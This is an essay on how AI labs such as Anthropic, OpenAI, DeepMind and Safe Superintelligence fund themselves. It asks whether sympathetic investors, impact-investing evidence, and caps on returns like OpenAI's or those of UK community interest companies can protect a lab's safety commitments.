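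Most of the Series B money, about $500 million, came from FTX. Bankman-Fried was then one of the most prominent funders of work on AI risk, so he would have passed almost any test of shared mission. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he had seen warning signs, so he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Choosing an investor who seemed to share the lab's mission had not ensured that he was honest, and the non-voting shares turned out to be the more useful precaution.

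The collapse also gave control of the shares to people Anthropic had not chosen. FTX's bankruptcy managers had to recover as much money as possible for its customers and other creditors, and that duty did not include protecting Anthropic's mission. According to Augment, they held roughly 8% of Anthropic and sold shares to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million. Court filings show that this was the first of two sales and that the largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

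Anthropic had some influence over the sale of FTX's stake, and ruled out Saudi money at that time. But it could only object to particular buyers, and a fund owned by Abu Dhabi, a neighboring monarchy, bought the largest part. Choosing FTX as an investor had not given Anthropic the power to choose who owned the shares next. The same problem can arise without a bankruptcy, for instance when a venture fund closes or an investor's heirs want cash.

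From 2023 Anthropic increasingly took money from its suppliers. Amazon bought convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. The notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The listing price of $83 was about 40 or 16 times those conversion prices. Amazon also benefits as a supplier, because Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade (Fortune, 2026).

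By May 2026 Anthropic was announcing investment and computing power together. In its Series H announcement, it described agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. At the listing, it placed $26 billion of non-voting stock with chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Anthropic was still choosing many of its investors, but now for what they could supply.

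### The Gulf memo

Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, which *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates to July 20, 2025. Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, but he now accepted that Anthropic would enrich dictators. In passages quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business.

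Amodei's reasoning matches the example of the lab that can't raise $80 billion. Anthropic wanted more money than its preferred investors had, so it had to relax its standards or accept a smaller role. He thought falling behind would also be bad for safety, because a lab at the frontier has more influence over how the industry behaves. The argument may be right, but a lab can use it to justify accepting money from almost anyone.

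Amodei did keep one condition, which was that the deal be a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", as The American Bazaar reported, so that the Gulf states would get a return but no influence. According to WIRED, he also recognized that the hope of money in later rounds would give them some soft power. This is the problem of instalments that Weiss describes. Amodei's answer was to accept only money that came without extra conditions, which depends on Anthropic being able to do without the next instalment.

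The Qatar Investment Authority joined the $13 billion round two months later, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX helped lead the $30 billion round in February 2026. Anthropic may not have needed them, since Mowshowitz observes that it has spent very little of what it raised. But most of its cash arrived in 2026, and in July 2025 Amodei could not have known how much other investors would offer. A lab that fears running out of money may lower its standards long before it runs short.

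### Why have investors asked for so little control?

Aghion and Bolton's theory suggests that founders who need huge sums will have to give up control. The leading labs seem to contradict this. Microsoft committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI and received only a non-voting observer seat on its board, which it later gave up. Amazon and Google owned about 28% of Anthropic after its listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Their shares generally carry no votes, and a company owned by the founders was due to hold 50.1% of the voting power (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*).

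Part of the explanation is that founders are limited by how much money they need relative to the company's value. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 was the largest in the table, but at the $965 billion valuation given by Anthropic (2026), investors received only 6.7% of the company. If a right to delay products had cut the valuation by 30%, as in the earlier example, they would have received 9.6% for the same money, a difference the founders could easily have accepted.

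Evidence from ordinary startups fits this. Hart describes a study of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies by the economists Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg. Investors had less control in later rounds. They took full control when a company did badly, and when it did very well they gave up most of their control but kept their share of the profits. The leading labs have done very well so far, so nobody has seen what their investors would demand in a bad year, which a long safety delay could help to cause.

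This explanation doesn't work for 2023 and 2024. Anthropic was reportedly worth about $18 billion in early 2024, and Amazon's $8 billion was large by comparison. The theory predicts that Amazon would want considerable control in return, but Amazon took no votes. It did get a large and growing customer, and such partnerships also came with the contractual rights the FTC described. The theory therefore fits better if control includes supply contracts as well as votes. Weiss suggests asking which backer a startup could least do without. In those years, Anthropic could probably have replaced a venture fund more easily than its main source of computing power.

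Investors may also pay almost full price for a lab whose founders can delay products because they expect the founders to use that power rarely or briefly. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety. If investors read it the same way, they had little reason to demand control or a lower price. Raising money easily is therefore poor evidence that a lab's safety commitments are secure, because a strong commitment should cost the founders something when they sell shares.

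Competition among investors has also helped founders limit investors' consent rights, as in the Goodwin example. Weiss warns that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on traits that few other startups share, and that two companies are too few to be sure. A lab with weaker models could copy Anthropic's terms and find no one willing to invest.

### DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, also had early investors who worried about AI. Tallinn and Elon Musk have both said that they invested partly to keep an eye on the technology. Founders Fund, a venture firm with more conventional aims, was another early backer. In January 2014 Google bought the company for a reported £400 million. The founders negotiated for an ethics board and a ban on military uses, but the early investors lost their stakes and the influence that came with them. The founders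 then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Careful investors with small stakes can't usually prevent a sale, and venture funds need sales to make their money.

Safe Superintelligence has tried to avoid commercial pressure by selling no products while it works on a safe AI system far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company with two colleagues in June 2024. They wrote in their launch statement that its business model left safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". However, its investors are conventional. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 from a group that included the well-known venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, and another $2 billion in 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion.

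A lab without products loses no sales when it spends six months on safety work, so its investors have less reason to object. But it has no income and must eventually ask investors for more money. At a $32 billion valuation, raising $2 billion means selling only about 6% of the company, which leaves the founders in a strong position for now. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and Sutskever refused. One of his co-founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta soon afterwards.

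## Do investors who care about a mission accept less and defend it?

Selecting sympathetic investors protects a lab's safety commitments only if those investors will give up money for the mission and resist people who threaten it. AI labs have had too few such investors to study, but impact investors have made similar promises for decades. Many of them invest through impact funds, which pool money from pension funds, foundations, banks and rich individuals to buy stakes in companies with a social goal. Researchers have measured what these investors give up, read their contracts, and asked what became of the companies after the funds sold them, and each set of findings is less encouraging than the one before.

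### How much return they give up

Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact investing*, compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 ordinary venture capital funds raised between 1995 and 2014. After they adjusted for year, industry, region and the managers' experience, impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less. Before adjustment, the average return was 11.6% a year in ordinary funds and 3.7% in impact funds, but the medians were only a percentage point apart, because a few very successful funds raised the ordinary funds' average.

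Barber and colleagues also studied the choices investors made beforehand, because a disappointing return doesn't prove that investors meant to accept less. They paired every investor active in a given year with every fund then raising money, about three million pairs in all, and estimated the return investors would have expected based on each fund's record. Then they measured how much a higher expected return and a stated social goal each raised the chance of an investment. Dividing the effect of the social goal (0.591) by the effect of expected return (3.354) gives 0.18, so the average investor valued the goal as much as 18 places in a ranking of 100 funds, or about 3.7 percentage points of return a year. A different way of forecasting returns gave 2.5 points.

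Over a fund's usual ten years, this is a substantial sacrifice. At 10% a year, $10 million grows to $25.9 million, compared with $20.6 million at 7.5% and $18.4 million at 6.3%, which is 21% to 29% less. In the earlier example, a lab that kept the right to delay unsafe products was worth 30% less to ordinary investors. Investors as generous as those in the study would pay close to full price for it.

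However, only some kinds of investor were this generous. The ranges in the table come from different versions of the estimate.

| Type of investor | Places in a ranking of 100 funds given up for a social goal |
|---|---|
| Development organizations | 14 to 27 |
| Public pension funds | 16 to 22 |
| Banks and insurers | 13 to 23 |
| Institutional asset managers | None detected, or 8 |
| Foundations | None detected, or 6 to 7 |
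| Corporations and most government funds | None detected |
| Endowments, wealth managers and private pension funds | None detected |

Development organizations have a social mission of their own. Banks and public pension funds face outside pressure, because US law requires banks to serve poorer neighborhoods and politicians want pension money to create local jobs. Funding a careful AI lab doesn't help a bank meet that requirement. The corporate and government group, which showed no willingness to give up returns, includes the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and technology companies such as Cisco. Anthropic's largest recent investors, including Amazon, Google and several Gulf funds, are of the same kind. More hopefully for labs, investors seemed to give up most for goals with little commercial value, such as protecting the environment, and preventing an AI disaster would fit that description.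 But Barber and colleagues call this result preliminary because they had few funds of each type.

Investors might also have backed impact funds because they mistakenly expected them to return as much as other funds. Barber and colleagues doubt this, because investors who had already backed an impact fund were more likely to choose another. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fund's final result takes about ten years, and many investors would have chosen their second fund before they knew how the first had turned out.

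Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2022), in *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds*, question whether impact investors give up returns at all. Venture funds tend to do well when the stock market rises, and investors could get that part of the return by buying ordinary stocks. Once Jeffers and colleagues removed it, impact funds fell 45 cents short of the stock market for every dollar invested, and venture funds fell 44 cents short. Ordinary funds of the same age, type and approximate size fell 31 cents short, but the gap between them and impact funds was not statistically significant.

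The two studies are compatible, because Jeffers and colleagues included only impact funds that aim for market returns. An investor in such a fund may earn no less than in ordinary venture capital. That makes the money easier to raise, but it doesn't show whether the investor would stay if the mission began to reduce returns.

### What their contracts protect

Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues (2021), in *Contracts with (Social) benefits*, read 207 legal documents from 53 impact funds. Some were contracts between a fund and its investors, and others between a fund and the companies it bought into. Nearly all the funds made specific promises to their investors, most often to examine a company's social effects before investing or to measure them afterwards. In 94% of funds, investors had an advisory committee, and in 43% that committee approved investments.

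Managers' pay, however, depended on profit, and only 9% of the funds tied any of it to social results. One of these funds gave managers their share of the profits only if its advisory committee agreed that the fund had met its social goals. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom theorized that people neglect the rest of a job when their pay depends only on the part that is easy to measure.

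Geczy and colleagues suggest that profit and mission sometimes go together. A company that brings clean energy to villages does good only while it stays in business, so a manager who works for profit also serves the mission. But some companies in the study had promised to hire people with criminal records, and they could perhaps earn more by dropping that promise. A safety commitment is like the hiring promise, because a lab can drop it and keep selling its models.

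The funds never held a majority of a company's votes, and usually held a quarter or less. They compensated through their contracts with companies, 80% of which guaranteed the fund a board seat and 43% of which let it veto departures from the business plan. A sympathetic investor could use a consent right like this veto to defend a six-month safety delay. A lab that chooses investors for their sympathy therefore undermines that choice if it sells them shares without votes or consent rights, because they can then do little to help when someone else wants to end the delay.

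Funds that were willing to accept lower returns wrote weaker protections into their contracts. They had a veto over changes of plan in 27% of contracts, compared with 49% for funds that wanted market returns. Geczy and colleagues think that people who already agree about the mission see less need for rigid terms. This may work well while these funds own the shares, but their trust in the company doesn't carry over to the next owner.

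Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School surveyed 222 impact funds around the world between 2020 and 2022. The funds stressed their social goals in marketing but gave more weight to finance in their internal processes, according to Mammoth Times' *Impact funds promote their social mission to the world* (2025).

### What happens when they sell

Most funds must eventually sell their stakes, but only 3% of the company contracts that Geczy and colleagues read required the mission to continue after the fund left.

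An earlier Wharton School report, *Great Expectations* (2015), was more optimistic. Managers of the 53 funds surveyed generally said that the missions of the companies they sold had survived. Sales that preserved the mission returned 33.5% a year, compared with 35.0% for all sales, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Impact Investing Returns as Good as S&P 500* (2015). On these figures, finding a buyer who would keep the mission reduced returns only slightly.

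But the managers were judging their own work, often soon after the sale, and had an interest in saying that it had gone well. In ImpactAlpha's *Great expectations for financial returns but questions about preservation of mission*, Cathy Clark of Duke University called their view that purpose and profit hardly conflict "a belief-based answer". Generocity's *This impact investment report offers good news* reports that Nick Ashburn of Wharton told entrepreneurs not to expect a mission to last unless a binding document protects it. An industry association, Impact Capital Managers (2023), later studied 230 sales by its members and described a growing set of legal tools for protecting a mission when a company is sold. Its headline result, though, was that 65% of the sales met or beat the funds' expectations for financial returns.

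Amoral drift, the takeover problem described earlier, can end a mission even if every owner wants it to survive. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of a company that can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. Polluting adds $50 of profit but does $60 of damage, so it leaves society $10 worse off. Shareholders who count each dollar of damage to others as a loss of more than 83 cents to themselves would vote against polluting.

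Now suppose the company has 100 shares, each with a different owner who would vote that way. Each share is worth $1.00 while the company stays clean. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $1.20 a share and announces that if more than half the owners accept, the rest will have to sell for $1.10.

| | An owner who sells gets | An owner who refuses has |
|---|---|---|
| The bid fails | $1.20, and can buy the share back for $1.00 | A share worth $1.00 |
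| The bid succeeds | $1.20 | $1.10 |

The owners all sell, because selling pays better in both cases and no owner feels responsible for the pollution when one sale is very unlikely to decide the outcome. The bidder pays $120 for a company that will make $150, and the owners get a result they would have voted against. ProMarket connects this to moral philosophy, since the owners judge a sale by its own consequences. A follower of Immanuel Kant would refuse to sell, because he acts only as everyone should act.

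A rich sympathizer can't profitably reverse the process, because the polluting company costs at least $150 to buy and is worth only $100 once it is clean. Everyone who cares about the damage would prefer that somebody else take the loss. Without restrictions on takeovers, control therefore shifts only toward owners who are indifferent to the damage.

Hart and Zingales think the problem is less serious in the United States than it once was. Court rulings have made it hard to pay reluctant owners much less than willing ones, and a common takeover defense called a poison pill effectively forces a bidder to win a vote first. The owners in the example would vote to keep the company clean. Drift can still continue because many directors and fund managers believe they must maximize the share price, a belief Hart and Zingales consider mistaken.

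Scattered owners who care about a mission can defend it better by voting together than by each deciding alone whether to sell. A bidder can't gain control by buying non-voting shares, but the holders of those shares can't vote against a bidder who buys control from someone else.

### Why stronger commitments may not attract more money

*Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2022) suggests that investors would not reward a lab for making stronger safety commitments. In the experiment, 527 experienced private investors chose between an ordinary fund and a sustainable one with the same financial prospects, and the researchers measured how much more they would pay in fees for the sustainable one. The choices had real consequences, because ten randomly selected participants received a €1,000 investment based on their answers.

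Some investors were offered a sustainable fund that saved half a ton of carbon dioxide, and others were offered one that saved five tons. Both groups would pay extra for the fund, but the second group would not pay significantly more than the first. The investors understood how much their fund saved. Afterwards, 95% could recall the exact figure, and those offered five tons were more likely to agree that the fund made a relevant contribution to fighting climate change. The amount investors would pay changed a great deal when the fund's past financial performance varied instead. A group of 125 wealthy investors with experience in impact investing gave similar results.

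Investors responded more to the size of the benefit when they saw two sustainable funds side by side, and would pay 28% more for the one with ten times the benefit. But cutting both funds' benefits to a tenth barely changed what investors would pay. Heeb and colleagues conclude that people pay for the good feeling of choosing the better option on offer. A lab might therefore raise as much money by promising a one-week delay as by promising a six-month one, if its rivals promise nothing.

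Heeb and colleagues cite a conflicting experiment by Bonnefon, Landier and others, in which the benefit was a donation to charity and people paid in proportion to its size. Expressing the benefit in money seems to make it easier to weigh against the cost. A lab could try this with safety, for instance by estimating the damage a delay would prevent, but investors would have much less reason to trust that estimate than the size of a donation.

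Investors may also overestimate how much good their money does. *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2025) found that the median private investor expected €10,000 in a green fund to offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert expected 2%, and the experts' most common answer was zero. Even sincere investors have less reason to check whether a company keeps its promises if they believe that buying its shares has already done the good.

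### When sympathetic money can change a company

Economic theory describes conditions under which mission-minded investors make a difference. The simplest is that they pay for the change they want. Suppose that a six-month delay will cost a lab's owners $3 billion, and sympathetic investors offer $13 billion for new shares that will be worth $10 billion after the delay, on condition that the lab goes ahead with it. The extra $3 billion covers the existing owners' loss. If the investors pay only what the shares are worth, the lab could get the same money from other investors and has no financial reason to accept the condition.

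Oehmke and Opp add in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* that such investors must care about the harm a company would do without their money. Investors who only want to avoid owning a careless lab will stay away from it, and others will fund it. Investors who do care about that harm achieve most when a company can't raise as much as it could use, because their money then allows the careful version of the business to grow. A small lab with few offers fits this condition better than one that turns investors away.

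*Investing for Impact* (Chowdhry, Davies and Waters, 2019) models owners who can't bind themselves to a social goal and so are tempted to put profit first once they have the money. In the model, socially minded investors counter this by holding part of the financial claim on the company, which leaves the owners less to gain from chasing profit. These investors can therefore do more good as part-owners than as donors, but they need a stake large enough to change the owners' incentives.

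Some shareholders do act on their values. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales describe a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on social and environmental issues, including demands that may lower a company's market value.

Competition can lead investors who care about the same harm to disagree about how to prevent it. Hart and Zingales raise the case of a company whose rival will do the damage if it holds back. Suppose the company would give up $50 of profit by staying clean, and a rival would then cause $50 of the $60 of damage anyway. Staying clean would prevent only $10 of damage, so even shareholders who care about others as much as themselves would vote to pollute. Similarly, a lab's most safety-minded investor might oppose a six-month delay because they believe a less careful competitor would take the lab's customers.

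### From small funds to enormous rounds

The impact funds in these studies were tiny compared with the leading AI labs. The 147 funds whose size Barber and colleagues knew raised about $19 billion in total over two decades. Anthropic raised more than three times as much in May 2026 alone. Geczy and colleagues put all impact investing in private companies at $33 billion in 2019, spread over more than 13,000 deals, or about $2.5 million each. Jeffers and colleagues cite an estimate of $715 billion under management in impact investments worldwide, but its owners have already committed it to many other causes.

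The sacrifices were small in dollars too. An investor typically put about $27 million into an impact fund, so giving up 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points cost roughly $0.7 million to $1 million a year. On a $10 billion stake in a lab, the same rate would cost $250 million to $370 million a year. A pension fund can absorb the smaller loss without much discussion, but its managers would have to defend the larger one to its members. US law generally forbids private pension funds to accept lower returns for a social goal, and Barber and colleagues found that investors under such restrictions were less willing to do so.

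The findings on contracts probably apply to AI labs better than those on returns. If funds with a quarter of the votes and a board seat rarely secure a company's mission beyond their own exit, an investor with 1% of a giant lab and no vote is unlikely to do so. The studies are less informative about the few very rich people who put their own money into AI labs because they fear a catastrophe. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first round, had a more personal reason to want caution than someone who buys a green fund.

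Hart and Zingales assume that a company's damage falls on people other than its shareholders, but an AI catastrophe could also harm the lab's investors, so all of them have some reason to favor a delay. They still have little reason to refuse a good offer for their shares, because selling a 1% stake would make an investor richer and leave them in almost the same danger.

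## How does a cap on returns change what investors want?

Few investors with billions of dollars will give up money for safety, so a lab may do better to accept ordinary investors and change what they stand to gain. A cap on returns can do this. Once an investor is due the maximum payout, they gain nothing if the lab becomes more valuable and don't lose money if a safety delay makes it somewhat less valuable. It is difficult to set a cap low enough to have this effect but high enough that people will still invest.

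### What a delay costs a capped investor

Suppose an investor pays a sum I for a share s of a lab, with a cap of k times the sum invested. If the lab turns out to be worth V, the investor receives the smaller of sV and kI:

payout = min(sV, kI)

The cap reduces the investor's payout only when the lab's value, V, is above kI/s. For example, an investor who pays $1 billion (I) for 10% (s) of a lab with a 100x cap (k) can receive at most $100 billion. A 10% share is worth that much when the lab is worth $1 trillion, so the cap reduces the payout only if the lab is worth more than $1 trillion.

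A safety delay that cuts the lab's value from $800 billion to $600 billion costs this investor $20 billion, the same as it would without a cap. A delay that cuts the value from $3 trillion to $2 trillion costs the investor nothing, though an uncapped investor would lose $100 billion. With a 10x cap, the investor would receive the maximum of $10 billion whenever the lab is worth more than $100 billion, so neither delay would cost anything.

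| Lab's value without the delay | Lab's value with the delay | Loss with no cap | Loss with a 100x cap | Loss with a 10x cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | $60 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $800 billion | $600 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | None |
| $1.2 trillion | $900 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion | None |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $100 billion | None | None |

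An investor who loses nothing from a delay has no financial reason to oppose it, and gains a reason to support it if carelessness could destroy the lab. Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, a six-month delay to fix a model would cost it $3 billion, and releasing the model without the fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankrupting it. An uncapped investor with 10% would lose $300 million from the delay but has an expected loss of $150 million from the release (a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $150 billion), so this investor should want the release. An investor capped at $100 billion loses nothing from the delay and has an expected loss of $100 million from the release, so this investor should want the delay.

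When returns are far below the cap, investors still have reason to gamble. Suppose a young lab can choose between a certain value of $200 billion and an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing. An investor with a 10% stake and a 100x cap would get $20 billion from the safe choice and an average of $50 billion from the gamble, the same as without a cap.

New funding rounds also raise the valuation the lab must reach before the cap limits an investor's returns. If the lab issues enough new shares to dilute the investor's 10% stake to 5%, the 100x cap takes effect only when the lab is worth more than $2 trillion.

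The money above the cap has to go to someone, who then bears the cost of a delay. OpenAI assigned the excess to the nonprofit that controlled the company. If every investor in such a lab had reached the cap, a fall in value from $3 trillion to $2 trillion would cost the nonprofit the whole $1 trillion. The arrangement protects safety only if the nonprofit's leaders care more about the delay than the money.

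### Why early investors need a high cap

An investor who wants a 20% annual return over ten years must expect to get back about 6.2 times the investment (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). If the investor sees a 5% chance of success and expects nothing otherwise, success must pay about 124 times the investment.

| Chance of success | Lowest cap the investor can accept | Lab's value at which that cap binds, if $1 billion buys 10% |
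|---|---|---|
| 5% | 124x | $1.24 trillion |
| 10% | 62x | $620 billion |
| 25% | 25x | $250 billion |
| 50% | 12x | $124 billion |
| 100% | 6.2x | $62 billion |

A 10x cap would have made the investor indifferent to both delays described above. But with a 5% chance of success, it returns an average of 50 cents per dollar invested, so nobody who wants a profit would accept it. A 100x cap returns five times the money on average, or 17.5% a year. That is close to what the investor wants, but the cap doesn't affect the investor's motives until the lab is worth $1 trillion. OpenAI defended its 100x cap as "commensurate with the risks in front of us".

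A lab can't make up for a low cap by selling investors a larger share, though it can compensate them that way for keeping the right to delay unsafe products. When the cap binds, the investor receives kI regardless of the share, so a 10x cap pays $10 billion on a $1 billion investment whether the investor owns 10% of the lab or half of it.

Later investors can accept lower multiples because they take less risk and wait less. One who sees a 50% chance of success within five years needs only 5x if the lab succeeds to average 20% a year. OpenAI expected to lower its caps in later rounds for this reason. But a lower cap can still bind later. Without dilution, a cap binds once the lab's value has grown by the capped multiple since the investor bought. The early investor's 100x cap on a $10 billion valuation binds at $1 trillion, while a 5x cap on a $500 billion valuation binds at $2.5 trillion.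 If the lab is worth $2 trillion, the early investor no longer minds a delay but the later one does, and the later one has probably put in far more money.

### Haste, rising caps and staff

A fixed cap limits how much investors receive but not how soon, so they still gain by reaching it quickly. A hundredfold return works out to 58% a year over ten years and 151% a year over five. For an investor who wants 20% a year, $100 billion that arrives six months late is worth about $91 billion. A safety delay that postpones the payout by six months can therefore cost this investor about $9 billion, even if the lab's value stays far above the cap.

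A cap that rises each year reduces the pressure to hurry. If it rises by 20% a year, the same investor loses nothing by waiting, because the larger payout makes up for the delay. OpenAI reportedly planned to raise its cap this way from 2025, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online post that collects what is known about the company's terms. But the cap soon stops mattering. After ten years of 20% increases, a 100x cap becomes a 619x cap, which in the example takes effect only above $6.2 trillion.

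Caps on staff equity work the same way, and OpenAI capped its employees' returns as well as its investors'. Suppose a lab caps staff shares at ten times their value when granted. An employee who joined when the lab was worth $30 billion reaches the cap at $300 billion, but a colleague who joined at $300 billion reaches it only at $3 trillion. A delay that cuts the lab's value from $800 billion to $600 billion costs the first employee nothing and the second a quarter of their shares' value. The first employee also has a financial reason to sell immediately and little financial reason to stay, so the lab could lose experienced people just when they no longer gain financially from rushing. A lab that keeps hiring will always have many employees who are far below their caps.

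### Why limits on profit can protect quality

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) explained why founders might limit their own profits, long before any AI lab did so. In its model, an entrepreneur sells a product, collects the money and only then decides how good the product will be. Buyers can't prove in court that the quality is poor. The entrepreneur saves money by cutting quality, but loses some reputation or feels some guilt.

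The owner of a for-profit company keeps every dollar saved by cutting quality. A nonprofit can't pay its profits to the people who control it, so its founder can enjoy them only as perks, such as better offices or shorter hours. A dollar of perks is worth d dollars of cash to the founder, where d is less than 1. Let c′(q) be the cost of a little more quality and b the guilt or lost reputation from a little less. The for-profit owner cuts quality until c′(q) = b, while the nonprofit's founder stops at the higher quality where d × c′(q) = b. Buyers foresee this and will pay the nonprofit more.

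Suppose that cutting quality saves $100 but causes guilt equivalent to losing $70, and that a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents in cash. A for-profit owner would make the cut, but a nonprofit's founder would not, because the founder can take the saving only as perks, which are worth $50.

| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Price that buyers will pay | $800 | $1,000 |
| Cost of making the product | $700 | $800 |
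| Profit | $100 | $200 |
| Value of that profit to the entrepreneur | $100 | $100 |
| Guilt or lost reputation | $70 | None |
| Entrepreneur's gain | $30 | $100 |

So even a selfish entrepreneur may choose to limit profits. But if buyers would pay $500 more in both cases, the entrepreneur gains $530 from the for-profit and $350 from the nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because its founder gives up too much. This is awkward for AI labs, whose founders and investors hope for some of the largest profits in history.

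Glaeser and Shleifer's theory fits AI safety in one respect, because customers can't easily check how carefully a lab tested its model. But in their model, buyers pay the founder more for the protection, whereas most of the people a lab's caution protects buy nothing from it. A cap is also cruder than nonprofit status. Nonprofit status makes every dollar of profit less valuable to the founder, while a cap leaves the investor the full value of each dollar up to the limit and nothing above it.

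Evidence for the theory is hard to collect. Glaeser and Shleifer cite research showing that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than nonprofit ones, which is a cheap way to keep patients calm. But researchers had trouble finding any difference in quality between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that researchers may struggle to measure the same things buyers can't verify. That may be true, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove.

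### Who can remove the cap

Glaeser and Shleifer's result also depends on the founder being unable to turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company after collecting the money. American nonprofit hospitals do convert, though the law restricts what they can then do with the profits.

A cap on investors' returns needs the same protection, because it limits what investors receive without reducing their votes. Investors who have reached their caps keep all their other means of influence and have a strong reason to want the cap removed. At a value of $3 trillion, the investor in the example receives $100 billion with the 100x cap and would receive $300 billion without it. Investors have no incentive to remove the cap until it binds, but after that the incentive grows as the lab's value rises. A lab that needs more money is also in a weak position to refuse, since new investors can make removing the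 cap a condition of their funding.

OpenAI removed its cap on returns in its 2025 restructuring, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, compared OpenAI with Craigslist and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and concluded that capped returns gave a company's mission limited practical protection, while a formal right to choose directors proved surprisingly robust. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, but governments have also tried limiting profits on a much larger scale.

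### Community interest companies

In 2005 the United Kingdom introduced the community interest company (CIC), a form of company for businesses with a social purpose. An asset lock stops a CIC's owners from taking out its assets for less than they are worth. CICs that sold shares to private investors could also pay out no more than 35% of their distributable profits as dividends. The yearly dividend on each share could not exceed a set percentage of the price originally paid for it, which at first was the Bank of England's interest rate plus five percentage points.

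The limit on each share became very tight when interest rates fell after the financial crisis. CICs complained that they couldn't attract outside money, according to Civil Society's *Regulator raises CIC dividend cap to 20 per cent*. The regulator raised the limit to 20% in 2010, but little changed. The CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013) counted 8,666 CICs, of which only 12% had a form that let them pay dividends to private investors. Very few had ever declared a dividend, and almost all of those had calculated it wrongly. One respondent wrote that the funds it managed had never invested in a CIC and were very unlikely to under the existing limits.

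The regulator used an example to show why raising the limit on each share would not help. Four founders each hold one £1 share in a CIC that makes £2,858. The 35% limit on total dividends leaves £1,000 to pay out, or £250 each. But even if the limit on each share rose to 40%, each founder could receive only 40 pence. A founder would need 625 shares to collect the full £250.

In October 2014 the regulator abolished the limit on each share but kept the 35% limit (CIC Regulator, *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place*, 2014). Groups close to the cooperative movement had opposed loosening the rules because they feared that CICs would become more like ordinary businesses. The limit on each share was a true cap that could make investors indifferent to profit, since an investor who had reached it gained nothing from higher profits. The 35% limit guarantees money for the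 community, but investors as a group can still receive £35 of every extra £100 of profit, so they always have something to gain from higher profits.

The change had no obvious effect on the number of CICs. The CIC Regulator's *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) lists 2,494 new CICs in the year before the change and 2,844 in the year to March 2018, a slow rise that had begun earlier. Dissolutions also kept rising. Growth sped up only after 2019, and there were 37,081 CICs by March 2025. These totals include many CICs that have no shareholders, so they don't show whether private investors became more willing to buy shares.

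### Limited-dividend housing

New York State tried a similar bargain in 1926 to get private builders to replace slums. A company that accepted limits on its rents and a 6% limit on its profits paid no property tax for up to 50 years. A state board approved its plans and could inspect its books. The tax break was meant to make up for the lost profit, but *From Slum Clearance to Economic Development* (Lavine, 2011) found that it did not attract enough investment. In ten years builders completed about a dozen projects totaling some 6,000 apartments. In 1938 New York City still had an estimated 64,000 old tenement buildings.

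The investors who did come forward mostly had a mission or no better offer. A clothing workers' union sponsored the first project, and the state's lieutenant governor helped to finance another. Fred French, who built the largest one, Knickerbocker Village, had wanted to house young Wall Street executives and accepted the profit limit because he could find no other financing in 1934. Most of his money came from a federal agency. Limiting his profit did not give him the reformers' goals. Rents were up to $12.50 a room, compared with an average of $5 in the slum he demolished, so few of the slum's residents could afford to return.

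The state attracted far more builders after 1955 by adding cheap loans for up to 95% of the cost, through the Mitchell-Lama program. The New York City Comptroller (2004) counted more than 149,000 apartments built in the city under the two programs, only about 9,500 of them under the 1926 law. Builders accepted limited profits once the government took over most of the financing, but an AI lab can't offer its investors that kind of support.

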